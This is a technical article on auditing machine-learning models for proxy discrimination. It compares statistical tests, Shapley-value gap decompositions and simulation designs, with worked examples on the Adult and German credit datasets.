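The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance does respond to such differences. It is the largest difference, over all possible cutoffs, between the shares of the two groups that fall below the cutoff. For the employer's test scores, the distance is 0.20, at a cutoff halfway between the two averages. Since each cutoff is also a possible hiring rule, the distance equals the largest demographic parity gap that any single threshold on the feature can produce.

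In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) compared several such tests on samples from a normal distribution and a Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails. They scaled both to have the same mean and variance. The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, which compares the groups' average ranks, did worst because the average ranks were equal too. The AUC of the raw feature values is a rescaled version of this test's statistic, so it misses the same differences. The Kuiper test, a variant of Kolmogorov–Smirnov, did best. Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that these classical tests work efficiently only on one-dimensional data.

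Mutual information measures how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the attribute. For a categorical feature X it is

$$I(X;A)=\sum_{x,a}P(x,a)\,\ln\frac{P(x,a)}{P(x)\,P(a)},$$

which is zero exactly when X and A are independent. It picks up any kind of relationship between the two, whatever its shape.

Weerts and colleagues calculated the mutual information between the categorical features in Adult and both sex and race. The highest score for sex was 0.271, for relationship, which records how someone is related to the householder. The highest for race was 0.094, for native country. Their counts reproduce the 0.271 in natural-log units, and in those units a perfect copy of sex would score only 0.64 on this dataset. Both scores therefore look misleadingly low on the 0-to-1 scale they describe. Relationship alone predicts sex with an AUC of 0.86.

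The counts also show which categories reveal sex. The people listed as husbands are 19,715 men and one woman, and those listed as wives are 2,328 women and three men. Most of the other categories are fairly mixed. Mutual information averages over all the categories, so a feature can reveal some people's sex with near certainty and still get a moderate score. For this reason, Weerts and colleagues recommend looking at the table of counts.

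The maximum mutual information also depends on the size of the group, and is 0.056 for a group that makes up 1% of the data. *TabChange* (2026), a method for changing one attribute of a record while keeping the record realistic, treats relationships as weak when mutual information is no more than 0.1, a threshold it takes from earlier work. That threshold may suit the method's purpose, but a proxy screen that used it would miss a feature that identified every member of a 1% group without error.

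### Predicting the attribute from everything else

The tests so far, including mutual information, examine one feature at a time, so they can miss features that reveal the group only in combination. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (2020) uses partial information decomposition to split what two features reveal about A into parts. The part that requires both features does not appear in the mutual information between A and either feature alone.

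The attribute AUC avoids this by using all the features at once. Predicting A from the other features as a test for discrimination goes back to *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014). The paper describes an auditor who has a company's data but not its algorithm, and who wants to certify that no algorithm using those data could breach the 80% rule, an American rule of thumb that one group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the other's.

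The measure of success is the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates in the two groups. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because, if one group makes up 90% of the data, always guessing that group gives 90% accuracy. The balanced error rate of that strategy is 50%, the same as for a coin flip.

The link to the 80% rule takes a few lines. Suppose a decision selects a share β of the minority and breaches the rule, so it selects more than 1.25β of the majority. Now use the decision as a guess about group membership, by guessing that everyone selected belongs to the majority and everyone rejected to the minority. This is wrong for β of the minority and for less than 1 − 1.25β of the majority. The balanced error rate is therefore below

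$$\frac{\beta + 1 - 1.25\beta}{2} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\beta}{8}.$$

If even the best possible classifier can't predict membership that well, no decision with this β can breach the rule.

The employer hires 15.9% of the lower-scoring group, so the limit is 0.480. The best guess at someone's group from the score has a balanced error rate of 0.401, which is below the limit, so the data get no certificate. This is the right result, because the hiring rates breach the rule. But the test is conservative. At this selection rate, a single normally distributed score can get a certificate only if the mean shift is below about 0.10, although a cutoff on the score wouldn't breach the rule until the shift reached about 0.15.

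Feldman and colleagues present the certificate as covering any classifier, but the proof covers only decisions that select at least a share β of the minority, where β is estimated from the data. A score with a shift of 0.09 would get the employer a certificate, but if the employer then hired only 0.6% of the minority, the ratio of hiring rates would fall to 78%. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) makes the general point that a high balanced error rate never rules out disparate impact by itself. A classifier that selects almost nobody has a balanced error rate near one half, whatever the ratio between its selection rates.

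Feldman and colleagues tested the procedure on Adult, the German credit data and the exam results of 118 firefighters from *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a US Supreme Court case about promotions. They made 20 altered versions of each dataset, reducing the group differences by varying amounts, and trained three kinds of classifier on each version. The procedure gave false certificates only in a few cases very close to the limit, which they attributed to error in estimating β. They also noted that a better classifier makes a more sensitive detector, so advances in machine learning that help models find subtle proxies also help auditors find them.

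The same idea works as a significance test. Lopez-Paz and Oquab train a classifier on part of the data to tell two equally large groups apart, then count how many of the remaining people it classifies correctly. If the groups have identical distributions, it should be right about half the time, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of doing better by chance. The test can cover many features and any shape of difference, but it can be less likely than a t-test to detect a simple shift in one feature. For example, if the groups differ only by a shift of 0.5 standard deviations in one feature, a test on 200 people with the best possible classifier detects the difference about 88% of the time at the 5% level. A one-sided t-test on the same people detects it 97% of the time and needs no training data. Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe a related trade-off, in which more flexible classifiers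 find more complicated patterns but leave less of the data for testing.

Cornacchia and colleagues trained random forests, neural networks and boosted trees to predict protected attributes, and tested them on a held-out 10% of records. On Adult, the AUC for predicting sex was about 0.94. They then removed the protected attributes and every feature with a correlation above 0.35, which left education, occupation, type of employer, capital gains, capital losses and weekly hours. Although each of these six features had passed the correlation screen, together they still gave an AUC of about 0.8, roughly what a single feature with a shift of 1.2 would give.

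On the German credit data, their random forest and boosted trees predicted sex with an AUC of 0.71, but their neural network reached only 0.51. An auditor who had tried only the neural network would have concluded that sex could not be predicted from the data. Cornacchia and colleagues call all the classifiers accurate, but their accuracy on this dataset was between 69% and 73%, and always guessing "male" would be right about 69% of the time. The test set had only 100 people, so the margin of error on the AUC is roughly 0.12. I read this as weak evidence that the features are a moderate proxy for sex.

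Weerts and colleagues recommend running this test with the same kind of model that makes the decisions, so that the test can find any relationship the deployed model could use. They also warn about making many comparisons. A lender that tests 100 features against five groups at the 5% level should expect about 25 false alarms even if no feature is related to any group.

Fagan (2025) takes the joint view further in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, and argues that courts should compare whole decision tools by their total proxy power. Under this proposal, if two algorithms predict loan repayment equally well and only one uses zip codes, the lender should prefer the one that doesn't. Fagan suggests that lawmakers could develop caps on proxy power over time.

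### Sharma's test for revealing values

Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, goes in the opposite direction, towards individual values of individual features. Sharma works for Upstart, a company that runs an AI lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has patent applications pending on the methods. The argument is that measures such as correlation and mutual information average over everyone, whereas a flexible model can single out one revealing value and treat the people who have it differently. The test therefore looks for the most revealing part of a feature:

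1. Choose a group and find its base rate π.
2. Cut the feature into regions. For a categorical feature each value is a region, and for a numeric one the regions can be deciles, each holding a tenth of the records.
3. Calculate the group's share of the records in each region, and take the highest share.
4. Choose the required strength of evidence, B, and calculate the threshold

$$T=\frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}.$$

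5. Flag the feature as a proxy if the highest share is at least T.

B is a Bayes factor, the number of times more common a region must be among group members than among everyone else. If the group makes up 20% of the data, the odds that a random person belongs to it are 1 to 4. A B of 19 raises those odds to 19 to 4, so group members make up 19/23 of the people in the region, or about 0.826.

A fixed threshold on the share would be simpler, but it would demand different amounts of evidence for different groups. Requiring a share of 95% amounts to a B of 19 for a group that makes up half the data, about 614 for a group of 3% and only 4.75 for a group of 80%. Because the highest of several shares tends to be too high by chance, Sharma recommends comparing T with a lower confidence bound. (The threshold also needs an adjustment when the lender has only estimates of people's race.)

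Sharma tested the method on simulated datasets of 10,000 records with π = 0.2, ten regions and B = 19. In one feature, the group's share rose smoothly with the feature's value. In another, the group was concentrated in the fifth decile. The third was a yes-or-no feature with a revealing value that only 1% of people had. The table gives average results at the strongest association, where B in the revealing region was 100.

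| Feature | Highest group share | Cramér's V | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth rise | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Local pocket | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Rare value | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.19 |

Correlation and AUC barely detect the pocket because it lies near the middle of the range and hardly moves the group's average. But the comparison makes the older measures look weaker than they are. Cramér's V, a measure of association for categories, is 0.61, which would worry most auditors. The AUC in the table comes from ranking people by the feature's raw value rather than by a trained classifier's scores. By construction, the pocket holds about 48% of the group and 0.5% of everyone else, so a decision tree trained on this one feature could reach an AUC of about 0.74. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance would be about 0.26.

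The rare value is a better argument for the new test. Only about 5% of the group has it, so even a perfectly trained classifier would have an AUC of about 0.52. But for those few people, the value is almost conclusive evidence of group membership.

The simulated pocket also fits exactly into one decile. If it had straddled two deciles equally, the group's share in each would have been about 54%, and the feature would have passed even at the strongest association. Sharma acknowledges that boundaries dilute pockets. In the simulation, this dilution reduced a true share of exactly 0.826 to a measured average of 0.78, just under the threshold. Sharma suggests using overlapping windows, which would require many more comparisons.

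Deciles are also too wide for small groups. A group that makes up 3% of the data can fill at most 30% of a decile, but its threshold at B = 19 is 37%, so the test can't flag a numeric feature for that group even if every member falls in the same decile. The same is true of any group below 5%. Narrower regions solve this but contain fewer people, so their shares are noisier.

### Results on census data

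On Adult, again at B = 19, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for being male, and "wife" and work in private households as proxies for being female. It flagged two countries of origin, Jamaica and Haiti, as proxies for being Black, and nine countries of origin as proxies for being an Asian-Pacific Islander. It flagged no proxies for being White or American Indian.

This is more informative than the single mutual information score of 0.094 for native country and race. Sharma points out that United States origin has higher mutual information with the Asian-Pacific category than any of the nine flagged countries, because so many people in the data have that origin. A ranking by mutual information would put United States origin first, even though it is evidence against membership in the category.

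The threshold leads to some odd results. The test flagged Ecuador as a proxy for the race category "other", which makes up 0.8% of the data, although only 45 people in the dataset have that origin and about three quarters of them belong to a different category. The test did not flag being married as a proxy for being male, because its B was only 3.8. But 61% of the men in the dataset are married and living with a civilian spouse, compared with 15% of the women, so a lender that approved only those people would have a demographic parity gap of 46 points. The test looks for a feature's most revealing value and doesn't measure how large a gap the feature could cause.

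For the second dataset, Sharma used 2018 census data for California from Folktables and a much lower B of 3. The test flagged educational attainment as a proxy for "some other race alone", a group with a base rate of 11.7%. Among people without a high-school diploma, the lower bound on the group's share was 0.29, just above the threshold of 0.28. At B = 19, the threshold would have been 0.72 and the feature would have passed.

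Dropping education lowered an income-prediction model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887, so Sharma also proposes a feature adjuster. It adds a correction to the feature, calculated from a person's other features, until no region reveals too much about group membership. In three neural-network versions, the adjuster kept 51% to 89% of education's contribution to accuracy. But the downstream model still receives those other features, so a flexible enough model could learn to subtract the correction and recover the original value.

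### Ten features that pass and reveal the group together

The test was designed for single features, and Sharma says that several features can each pass and still jointly reveal the group. This can happen on a large scale when feature means differ between groups.

If a normally distributed feature has a shift of 1 between a group that makes up 20% of the data and everyone else, the group's share of the top decile is about 0.55. This share corresponds to a B of about 5 and is well below the 0.826 required at B = 19. A single normal feature would need a shift of about 1.8 to fail the test.

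Now suppose a dataset has ten such features, independent of one another within each group. All ten pass. Their combined shift is √10, or 3.16, so a classifier that adds them up predicts membership with an AUC of

$$\Phi(3.16/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.99.$$

If the lender had stored the sum of the ten features as a single feature, the group would make up over 99% of its top decile, and the test would flag it. The formula for R² implies that a linear model trained on labels biased against the group would absorb about 62% of the bias through these ten features.

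The user chooses B, and at B = 4 the test would flag all ten features. But it can still miss a larger set of weaker ones. Forty independent features with shifts of 0.5 have the same combined shift of 3.16, and each has a B of only about 2.3, so all of them would pass even at the B of 3 that Sharma used for Folktables. Real features overlap more than this, as in the primary-care records, so the joint AUC would usually be lower. An auditor can measure it by training a classifier on all the features together.

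Sharma suggests using features that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores, to choose B. This keeps the test in line with existing practice, but it gives no independent reason to think the accepted features are harmless.

### Why a revealing feature may still go unused

None of these tests uses the outcome the model predicts or the weights it learns. They measure proxy capacity, so their results don't depend on whether a model relies on a feature. In the simulation by Lipton and colleagues, the ordinary classifier ignored hair length and the parity-constrained classifier relied on it, but these tests would give the same results for both.

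Weerts and colleagues point out that a model may not use a feature that reveals group membership, even when that feature helps to predict the outcome. If training penalises complexity, the model may rely on other, more informative features instead. Even when a model uses a proxy, the effect may not disadvantage the group. To establish whether a model uses a proxy, an auditor has to change the feature and see whether the output changes, which requires access to the model.

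## Testing the model: which features produce the gap in its decisions

The weight-times-shift identity divides a gap in average scores among the features, but only when the score is a weighted sum of them. To do the same for boosted trees or neural networks, an auditor first needs a way to divide each prediction among the features.

### Dividing up one prediction

The most common way is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Suppose an auditor starts from the model's average output over the whole population and reveals one applicant's features one at a time, recording how much the expected output changes at each step. The changes depend on the order, so the auditor averages them over every possible order. A feature's average change is its attribution for that applicant. With p features, which together make up the set N, the attribution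 of feature j is

$$S_j=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|T|!\,(p-|T|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(T\cup\{j\})-v(T)\bigr],$$

where T is a set of features revealed before j, and v(T) is the expected output once the values in T are known. Every order starts at the population average and ends at the applicant's actual output, so the attributions always add up to the difference between the two.

There are two common definitions of v(T). The interventional version keeps the revealed features at the applicant's values and draws the rest from the whole population. The observational version draws the rest only from people who share the revealed values. For a weighted sum, the interventional attribution is simply

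$$S_j = w_j(x_j-\mu_j),$$

where μ_j is the feature's population average. If income has a weight of 2 and an applicant earns one standard deviation more than average, income adds 2 points to that applicant's score.

### From one prediction to a gap between groups

Scott Lundberg, a co-developer of the SHAP software for computing Shapley values, extended the idea to groups in 2020. The auditor averages each feature's attributions within each group and subtracts one average from the other. SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* demonstrates this for demographic parity, and leaves the choice of fairness measure to the user. Since each person's attributions add up to their output minus a constant, the differences add up to the gap in average output:

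$$E[f\mid A=1]-E[f\mid A=0]=\sum_j\bigl(E[S_j\mid A=1]-E[S_j\mid A=0]\bigr).$$

For a weighted sum, μ_j cancels and each term becomes w_jδ_j, the weight times the difference in averages. Lundberg's method therefore extends the earlier identity to models without weights. For the lender whose two shifts cancelled, it gives +1 for income and −1 for job tenure.

The method shares the identity's main limitation: it doesn't account for how the finished model got its weights. In Žliobaitė's salary example, it attributes the whole gap of 333 to education, although 73 of that came from the penalty on immigrants in the training records.

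In *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) multiply the model's output by 1/P(A=0) for people in one group and by −1/P(A=1) for people in the other, compute Shapley values for the result and average them over everyone. This is algebraically the same as averaging the Shapley values of the original output within each group and subtracting one average from the other. They also adapt the method to measures that compare people with the same true outcome, such as the equal opportunity gap.

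Their experiment on Adult shows why looking only at the protected attribute's attribution is a poor test. The original model used sex as an input and had a demographic parity gap of 0.193. Begley and colleagues retrained it with a penalty on the influence of sex, which reduced that feature's part of the gap to zero. But the parts for marital status and relationship grew, the total gap fell only to 0.184, and the two models agreed on more than 98% of the test cases. A developer can therefore manipulate the explanations of individual features without changing the decisions much. The parts must still add up to the gap, so an auditor who checks the total will notice that it has barely moved.

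### Averages, decisions and whole distributions

A decomposition of average scores can also miss a gap in decisions. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two features, X₁ and X₂, that are independent fair coin flips coded 0 or 1. The score is X₁ − X₂, and the protected attribute A is 1 when the flips match. Everyone in the matching group scores 0, while half of the other group scores 1 and half scores −1. The average score and each feature's average attribution are 0 in both groups. Yet a lender that approved everyone with a score above 0.5 would approve nobody in the matching group and half of the other group.

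Decomposing the decision, coded 0 or 1, instead of the score solves this problem. Each feature then accounts for 25 percentage points of the 50-point gap.

This requires a fixed cutoff, and lenders often choose cutoffs after building the model. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues at the credit-card company Discover, 2020) therefore compares the groups' whole score distributions using the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average distance that one group's scores would have to move to match the other's distribution. It also equals the demographic parity gap added up over all possible cutoffs. In the coin example the distance is 1, but half of the movement is upwards and half downwards, so the groups' averages are equal. If one group scores lower at every point of the distribution, as with a simple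 mean shift in a single feature, the distance equals the difference in averages.

Miroshnikov and colleagues measure a feature's contribution by comparing the distributions of its attributions in the two groups. These contributions need not add up to the total. In the coin example, both features' contributions are zero because neither feature's attributions, taken alone, differ between groups. A second version applies the Shapley calculation to the distance itself. The contributions then add up to the total, and in the coin example each feature's contribution is half of it.

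Estimated contributions also contain sampling error. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) derives a significance test for whether a feature contributes equally to the two groups' outcomes. In the paper's results on Adult, age, weekly hours and marital status contribute to the gap between men and women. The test uses a formula instead of repeated resampling, so it runs faster. Exact Shapley values are slow to compute because the number of feature sets doubles with each added feature. The paper therefore considers related measures, one of which takes time proportional to the number of features.

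Amri-Jouidel and colleagues argue that a feature's contribution to each group's acceptance rate matters, as well as the difference between those contributions. If income raises acceptance rates for both sexes but more for men, reducing its influence narrows the gap by making both worse off. If marital status raises men's rate and lowers women's, reducing its influence helps women. This advice depends on the baseline used for the attributions. If the model is a weighted sum and the baseline is the population average, each feature's attributions average zero over the whole population. A feature that raises one group's average must then lower the other's, so a feature can never appear to raise both.

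### Correlated features and the effect of removing one

When features share information, the two versions of the Shapley value can divide the same gap differently. *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (Dutta, Venkatesh and Grover, 2022) gives an example with two course grades that are always identical. Each grade equals a group indicator plus an independent measure of ability, and the admission score uses only the first grade. The two groups' average scores differ by 1. The interventional version assigns this whole gap to the first grade, while the observational version assigns half to each grade because knowing either one reveals the other.

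Dutta and colleagues recommend an interventional measure when the auditor can query the model. They developed a purely statistical measure for cases where the auditor can't, or where a person makes the final decision using information that the model lacks. They call the result of the statistical measure a feature's "potential" contribution, because nobody has checked whether changing the feature would change the disparity.

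Even the interventional division can be partly arbitrary. A model that used only the second grade, or gave each grade half the weight, would make the same decisions, and a small change in training could produce any of these models. Adding up the contributions of strongly correlated features and reporting them as a group is safer. Miroshnikov and colleagues group features in a similar way, which brings the two versions of the Shapley value closer together.

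A feature's contribution also doesn't predict what would happen if the developer removed it and retrained the model. In the earlier example, male and female applicants had the same average age, but women had half a standard deviation less work experience. If neither feature is relevant to the outcome and the records contain label bias g against women, a linear model trained on both features has a gap of about 0.15g. The decomposition assigns all of this gap to experience, because age has no mean shift. But retraining without age, whose contribution is zero, would reduce the gap by about 60%, to about 0.06g.

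Attribution describes how a trained model's output depends on its inputs. It doesn't show whether the protected attribute caused a feature to differ between groups, or whether the feature is a legitimate basis for the decision.

### The Equal Treatment Inspector

Contributions that cancel, like those of income and tenure, raise a further question. Has a lender treated two groups equally if their average scores match only because one feature helps a group as much as another hurts it? Mougan and colleagues say no. They define equal treatment as statistical independence between the whole list of a person's attributions and the protected attribute:

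$$(S_1,\dots,S_p)\perp A.$$

To test this, they use a second classifier, the Equal Treatment Inspector:

1. Split the data into three parts and train the model on the first.
2. Compute the model's attributions for everyone in the second part, and train the inspector to predict A from them.
3. Compute attributions for the third part and measure the inspector's AUC there.
4. Test whether the AUC differs from 0.5.

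This is Lopez-Paz and Oquab's classifier test applied to attributions, with AUC in place of accuracy so that the groups can have different sizes. If the attributions are independent of A, the probability of group membership is the same whatever their values, so every classifier that uses only them has a true AUC of 0.5. For the last step, Mougan and colleagues prefer the Brunner–Munzel test to the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, which assumes that the distributions of the inspector's scores have the same shape in both groups.

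Equal treatment in this sense implies demographic parity. The model's output for a person is the population average plus the sum of that person's attributions. If the attributions have the same distribution in both groups, so does the output, and the groups have equal average scores and equal approval rates at every cutoff.

The reverse doesn't hold, as Mougan and colleagues show with an example in which two shifts cancel out. The model adds two features, f = X₁ + X₂. In the first group, X₁ follows a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and X₂ is spread evenly between −3 and −1. In the second group, the two features swap distributions. The sum has the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds exactly.

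Both features average 0 over the whole population when the groups are equal in size, so the interventional attributions equal the features' values. The difference between the groups is 4 for X₁ and −4 for X₂. A simple inspector can tell the groups apart almost perfectly.

The paper's own calculation subtracts each group's average from the features, which leaves a normal and a uniform distribution, both centred on zero. This matches the observational version almost exactly because either feature nearly always reveals the group. The attributions still depend on group membership, since the two distributions swap places between the groups, but their averages no longer differ. A logistic regression inspector, the kind used in the paper's main experiments, would then have a true AUC of 0.5, by the theorem behind LEACE. The choice of Shapley version therefore determines whether this inspector detects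 the dependence on group in this example. The choice mattered far less on real data. With linear models on four US census tasks, Mougan and colleagues found nearly identical AUCs for both versions, such as 0.736 for income.

An inspector that finds nothing may be too weak. Logistic regression would also miss the coin-flip example, which a more flexible inspector could detect.

Another example in the paper shows the advantage of testing the attributions instead of the data. A dataset has three independent features, of which only X₃ is related to A, and the model gives X₃ a weight of zero. An inspector trained on the raw features would raise a false alarm, but one trained on the attributions would not, because the attributions for X₃ are all zero.

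For a weighted sum, though, the inspector's AUC doesn't measure how much the model relies on a proxy, because the attributions are rescaled copies of the features and rescaling doesn't change how well they predict A. A feature therefore gives the best possible inspector as much information with a weight of 0.001 as with a weight of 1. The inspector's coefficients can be misleading too. In the paper's formula for a linear inspector, the coefficient on a feature's attribution is inversely proportional to the model's weight on that feature, so the less the model uses a proxy, the larger its coefficient. Software that penalises large coefficients limits this in practice. An auditor should report the gap decomposition alongside the AUC to show how large each feature's effect is.

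The name "equal treatment" is also disputable, because a weighted sum applies the same formula to everyone yet fails the test whenever a feature it uses has a mean shift, even if that feature is relevant and accurately recorded. The test detects that features with different distributions influence the output, but it doesn't determine whether that influence is unfair. Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), contains a revised version of the paper with the same definition and lemmas.

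### Proxy use inside the model

The methods so far analyze whole features, but a model might combine parts of several features into a proxy. Datta and colleagues look for such proxies inside the model's code. They define a model as having proxy use if one of its intermediate computations is both associated with the protected attribute and influences the output.

The association has to run in both directions. In its strictest form, the protected attribute and the result of the computation must each determine the other. If only the last digit of a postcode reveals race, the digit is a proxy and the full postcode is not. Datta and colleagues argue that a one-way definition would prohibit most trained models, because a large enough set of inputs can predict almost any protected attribute.

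A computation is influential if changing its result, while keeping everything else fixed, can change the decision. One way to measure its influence is to replace a person's result with a randomly chosen person's and record how often the decision changes. Suppose half of a bank's applicants live in white postcodes and the bank lends only to that half. Checking whether an applicant's postcode is white then has an influence of 0.5, because a random replacement changes the decision half the time.

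Datta and colleagues' framework reports each instance of proxy use, and a person decides whether it is acceptable, for example because of a business necessity.

They also prove that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can satisfy a set of natural requirements for proxy use. The auditor therefore needs the model's code, and the result can depend on how that code is written.

A related problem affects any test that changes the protected attribute and checks whether the decision changes. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, note that the German credit data contain no single women who want a loan for a car. A model that approves single people who want car loans and a model that approves single men who want car loans would therefore make identical decisions for everyone in the data, but only the second would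 change its decision if an applicant's sex changed. Sonna and Grastien prove that such a pair of models exists whenever a proxy, as they define it, exists.

They also propose treating a decision as biased if every set of facts sufficient to explain it either includes the protected attribute or applies only to real people from one group. This rule would catch both models, but it would ignore the employer's test score, because the score doesn't identify anyone's group with certainty. The rule also requires treating any combination of facts missing from one dataset as impossible.

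### Proxy use in linear models

Searching a program for intermediate computations is slow for large models, and for a weighted sum it is also ambiguous, because the terms can be added in any order. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, replace intermediate computations with components. A component keeps any fraction of each term:

$$P=\alpha_1w_1X_1+\dots+\alpha_kw_kX_k,\qquad 0\le\alpha_j\le1.$$

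A component's association with A is the squared correlation between the two. Its influence is its variance divided by the variance of the whole score. The model has proxy use if some component reaches a chosen threshold on both measures. A component can include fractions of terms because half of one term plus all of another may track A better than any combination of complete terms.

In the example of two opposite shifts, X₁ is a component. Its variance is 4.67, of which 4 lies between the groups, so its association with A is 0.86. The complete score has a variance of 1.33, so the component's influence is 3.5. Influence can exceed 1 when terms cancel. The model would fail the test at almost any threshold, although the complete score has no association with A.

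Yeom and colleagues also consider a predictive policing model "repaired" by lowering the risk scores of arbitrarily chosen members of the disadvantaged group until the group averages match. Those whose scores stayed the same are no better off. The repaired model still contains the original as a component, so the test detects it.

If average scores differ between groups, the score is correlated with A, so the whole model counts as a proxy at some threshold. The auditor's choice of threshold therefore matters a lot. With groups of equal size, an association threshold of 0.1 would not flag the employer's test score, which has an influence of 1 but an association of only 0.06.

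Yeom and colleagues use optimisation to find the most influential component above the association threshold. The exact problem can be too hard to solve, but they also give a faster approximation that never misses a proxy and can flag components that aren't proxies. The auditor can also exempt an input whose use is justified and search for proxies that don't depend on it. In one of two law-enforcement datasets, the strongest remaining proxy was much weaker after one input was exempted, which suggests that most of the problem came from that input.

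### Whether group still matters given legitimate features

A broader kind of test builds on exempting inputs by checking whether group membership still predicts a model's output among people with the same legitimate features. Ferrara presents one for rankings, called CONDOR. It requires the ranking, the legitimate features X and the protected attribute, but no access to the model.

CONDOR first measures how similar each pair of people is in their features, their protected attribute and their rank. It then removes the part of the similarity in rank and in the protected attribute that the features can predict, and measures how strongly the remainders are associated, on a scale from 0 to 1. To test whether the result could be due to chance, it estimates the probability of group membership from the features, draws 1,000 sets of artificial memberships from those probabilities and recalculates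 the score for each set. The p-value is the share of artificial scores at least as high as the real one.

Ferrara combines this with an ordinary test of whether group and rank are associated overall:

| Associated overall? | Still associated given X? | Ferrara's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No influence |
| Yes | No | Indirect influence through X |
| Yes | Yes | Direct influence |
| No | Yes | Causally impossible |

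The last row of the table is wrong as stated. Ferrara's proof assumes that an open causal path always produces an association, which fails when two paths cancel. Suppose the employer adds half a point to every test score in the lower-scoring group. Both groups now have the same distribution of scores, so group and rank have no overall association. But among people with the same original score, group membership determines who ranks higher. An employer can deliberately produce the same pattern in hiring decisions by using the separate thresholds that Lipton and colleagues proposed. An auditor who took the table literally would dismiss this pattern as an error.

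The "direct influence" row also needs careful interpretation, because an association can remain when a relevant feature was not recorded. Ferrara applied CONDOR to five public datasets, using the outcome recorded in each as the ranking. Most protected attributes appeared to have no influence, but race appeared to have a direct influence in Adult. The outcome in Adult is people's actual income, so the result could reflect discrimination in pay or relevant differences that the census did not record.

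For a trained classifier that doesn't receive A, the result depends on which features the auditor counts as legitimate and includes in X. If X includes every input, the output is a fixed function of X, so group membership can't help predict it. The employer's original rule passes because two people with the same score always get the same decision. Žliobaitė's salary model also passes once the auditor accounts for education, despite the bias it learned. To detect a proxy, the auditor has to leave it out of X. If a hiring model uses both experience and height, and the auditor accounts only for experience, sex will still predict the score because men are taller on average.

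## Simulations with shifted feature means and what they have found

An auditor who runs one of these tests on real data has little to check the answer against. If a test traces a gap between men and women to a lender's income feature, women may really earn less, or the lender's records may understate what they earn, and the data look the same either way. In a simulation, the researcher writes the rules that generate the data, so they know which features are shifted and whether the labels are biased. They can then count how often a detector finds a problem, misses one or raises a false alarm.

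The usual recipe has six steps:

1. Draw each person's group at random, with a chosen share in each group.
2. Draw the features, adding a chosen amount to one group's average on some of them.
3. Calculate each person's true outcome, then a recorded outcome that may contain errors against one group.
4. Train a classifier on the features and the recorded outcomes, leaving out the protected attribute.
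5. Run the detector and note whether it raises an alarm.
6. Repeat for several shift sizes, including zero, and for many seeds. (A seed is the number that starts the computer's random draws, so each new seed gives a fresh dataset made by the same rules.)

When every shift is zero and the labels are correct, the dataset is a null case, so any alarm is a false alarm. For the other datasets, the detector's hit rate is the share of runs in which it raises an alarm.

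The researcher has to decide beforehand what counts as a correct detection. If a feature is shifted but the classifier ignores it, flagging it is correct when the test is meant to measure proxy capacity, but a false alarm when the test is meant to detect proxy use.

Detection also depends on the size of the shift. With 10,000 people in two equal groups, the employer's shift of 0.5 is 25 standard errors, so almost any test that compares averages will detect it. Detectors differ in performance only at much smaller shifts. At 0.05, for example, a t-test detects the difference about 70% of the time.

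### Lundberg's credit simulation

The SHAP documentation gives the full code of Lundberg's simulation, so readers can calculate the size of each bias. The simulation has 10,000 loan applicants, about half of them women. Each applicant has four hidden traits (income stability, income, spending restraint and consistency), which are random numbers between 0 and 1. Their product is the applicant's quality as a customer, and the 40% of applicants with the lowest quality default. Sex affects neither the traits nor the defaults, so men and women have the same true default rate.

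The lender sees only job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments, which are noisy functions of the hidden traits. The classifier consists of 500 boosted trees with one split each, so its score, the log-odds of default, is a sum of separate curves, one per feature, with no interactions between features. Lundberg uses Shapley values to divide the gap in the average score among the features.

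The seven scenarios differ in the errors that Lundberg adds to the data and in the inputs that the classifier receives:

| Scenario | Change | Women's average predicted risk, compared with men's | Source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Same | None |
| B | Women's reported income is 15,000 too low on average | Higher | Reported income |
| C | Women's late payments are about 1 too low on average | Lower | Late payments |
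| D | Women's recorded default rate is 30% instead of 40% | Same | None |
| E | D, plus a "Brand X" score related to sex | Lower | Brand X score |
| F | E, plus women's job history about 1 unit too low on average | About the same | Job history and Brand X score, in opposite directions |
| G | F, plus sex as an input | Lower | Job history and sex, in opposite directions |

Scenario A is the null case. In scenario B, the code subtracts a random amount between 0 and 30,000 from each woman's reported income. The average reduction is slightly under 15,000, because reported income can't fall below zero, and it shifts the mean by about half a standard deviation. The shift in scenario C is larger, about 0.9 standard deviations, and favours women. The decomposition finds the right feature in both B and C.

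Lundberg points out that the decomposition in scenario B would look the same if women really earned less. The code includes a setting that lowers women's actual income, but none of the seven scenarios uses it.

Scenario D introduces label bias. The code sets the default threshold at the 40th percentile of customer quality for men and at the 30th for women, which removes a quarter of women's recorded defaults. The removed defaults are those of the women who came closest to repaying.

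No gap appears between men and women, because none of the four features has a mean shift. The two-term formula predicts this, since δ and R² are both zero. As in the salary example, the model spreads the label bias over everyone, so it underestimates the average risk of both men and women by about 5 percentage points (35% instead of 40%). A detector that reports no gap is therefore correct about the model, but an auditor can't conclude from its report that the labels are sound.

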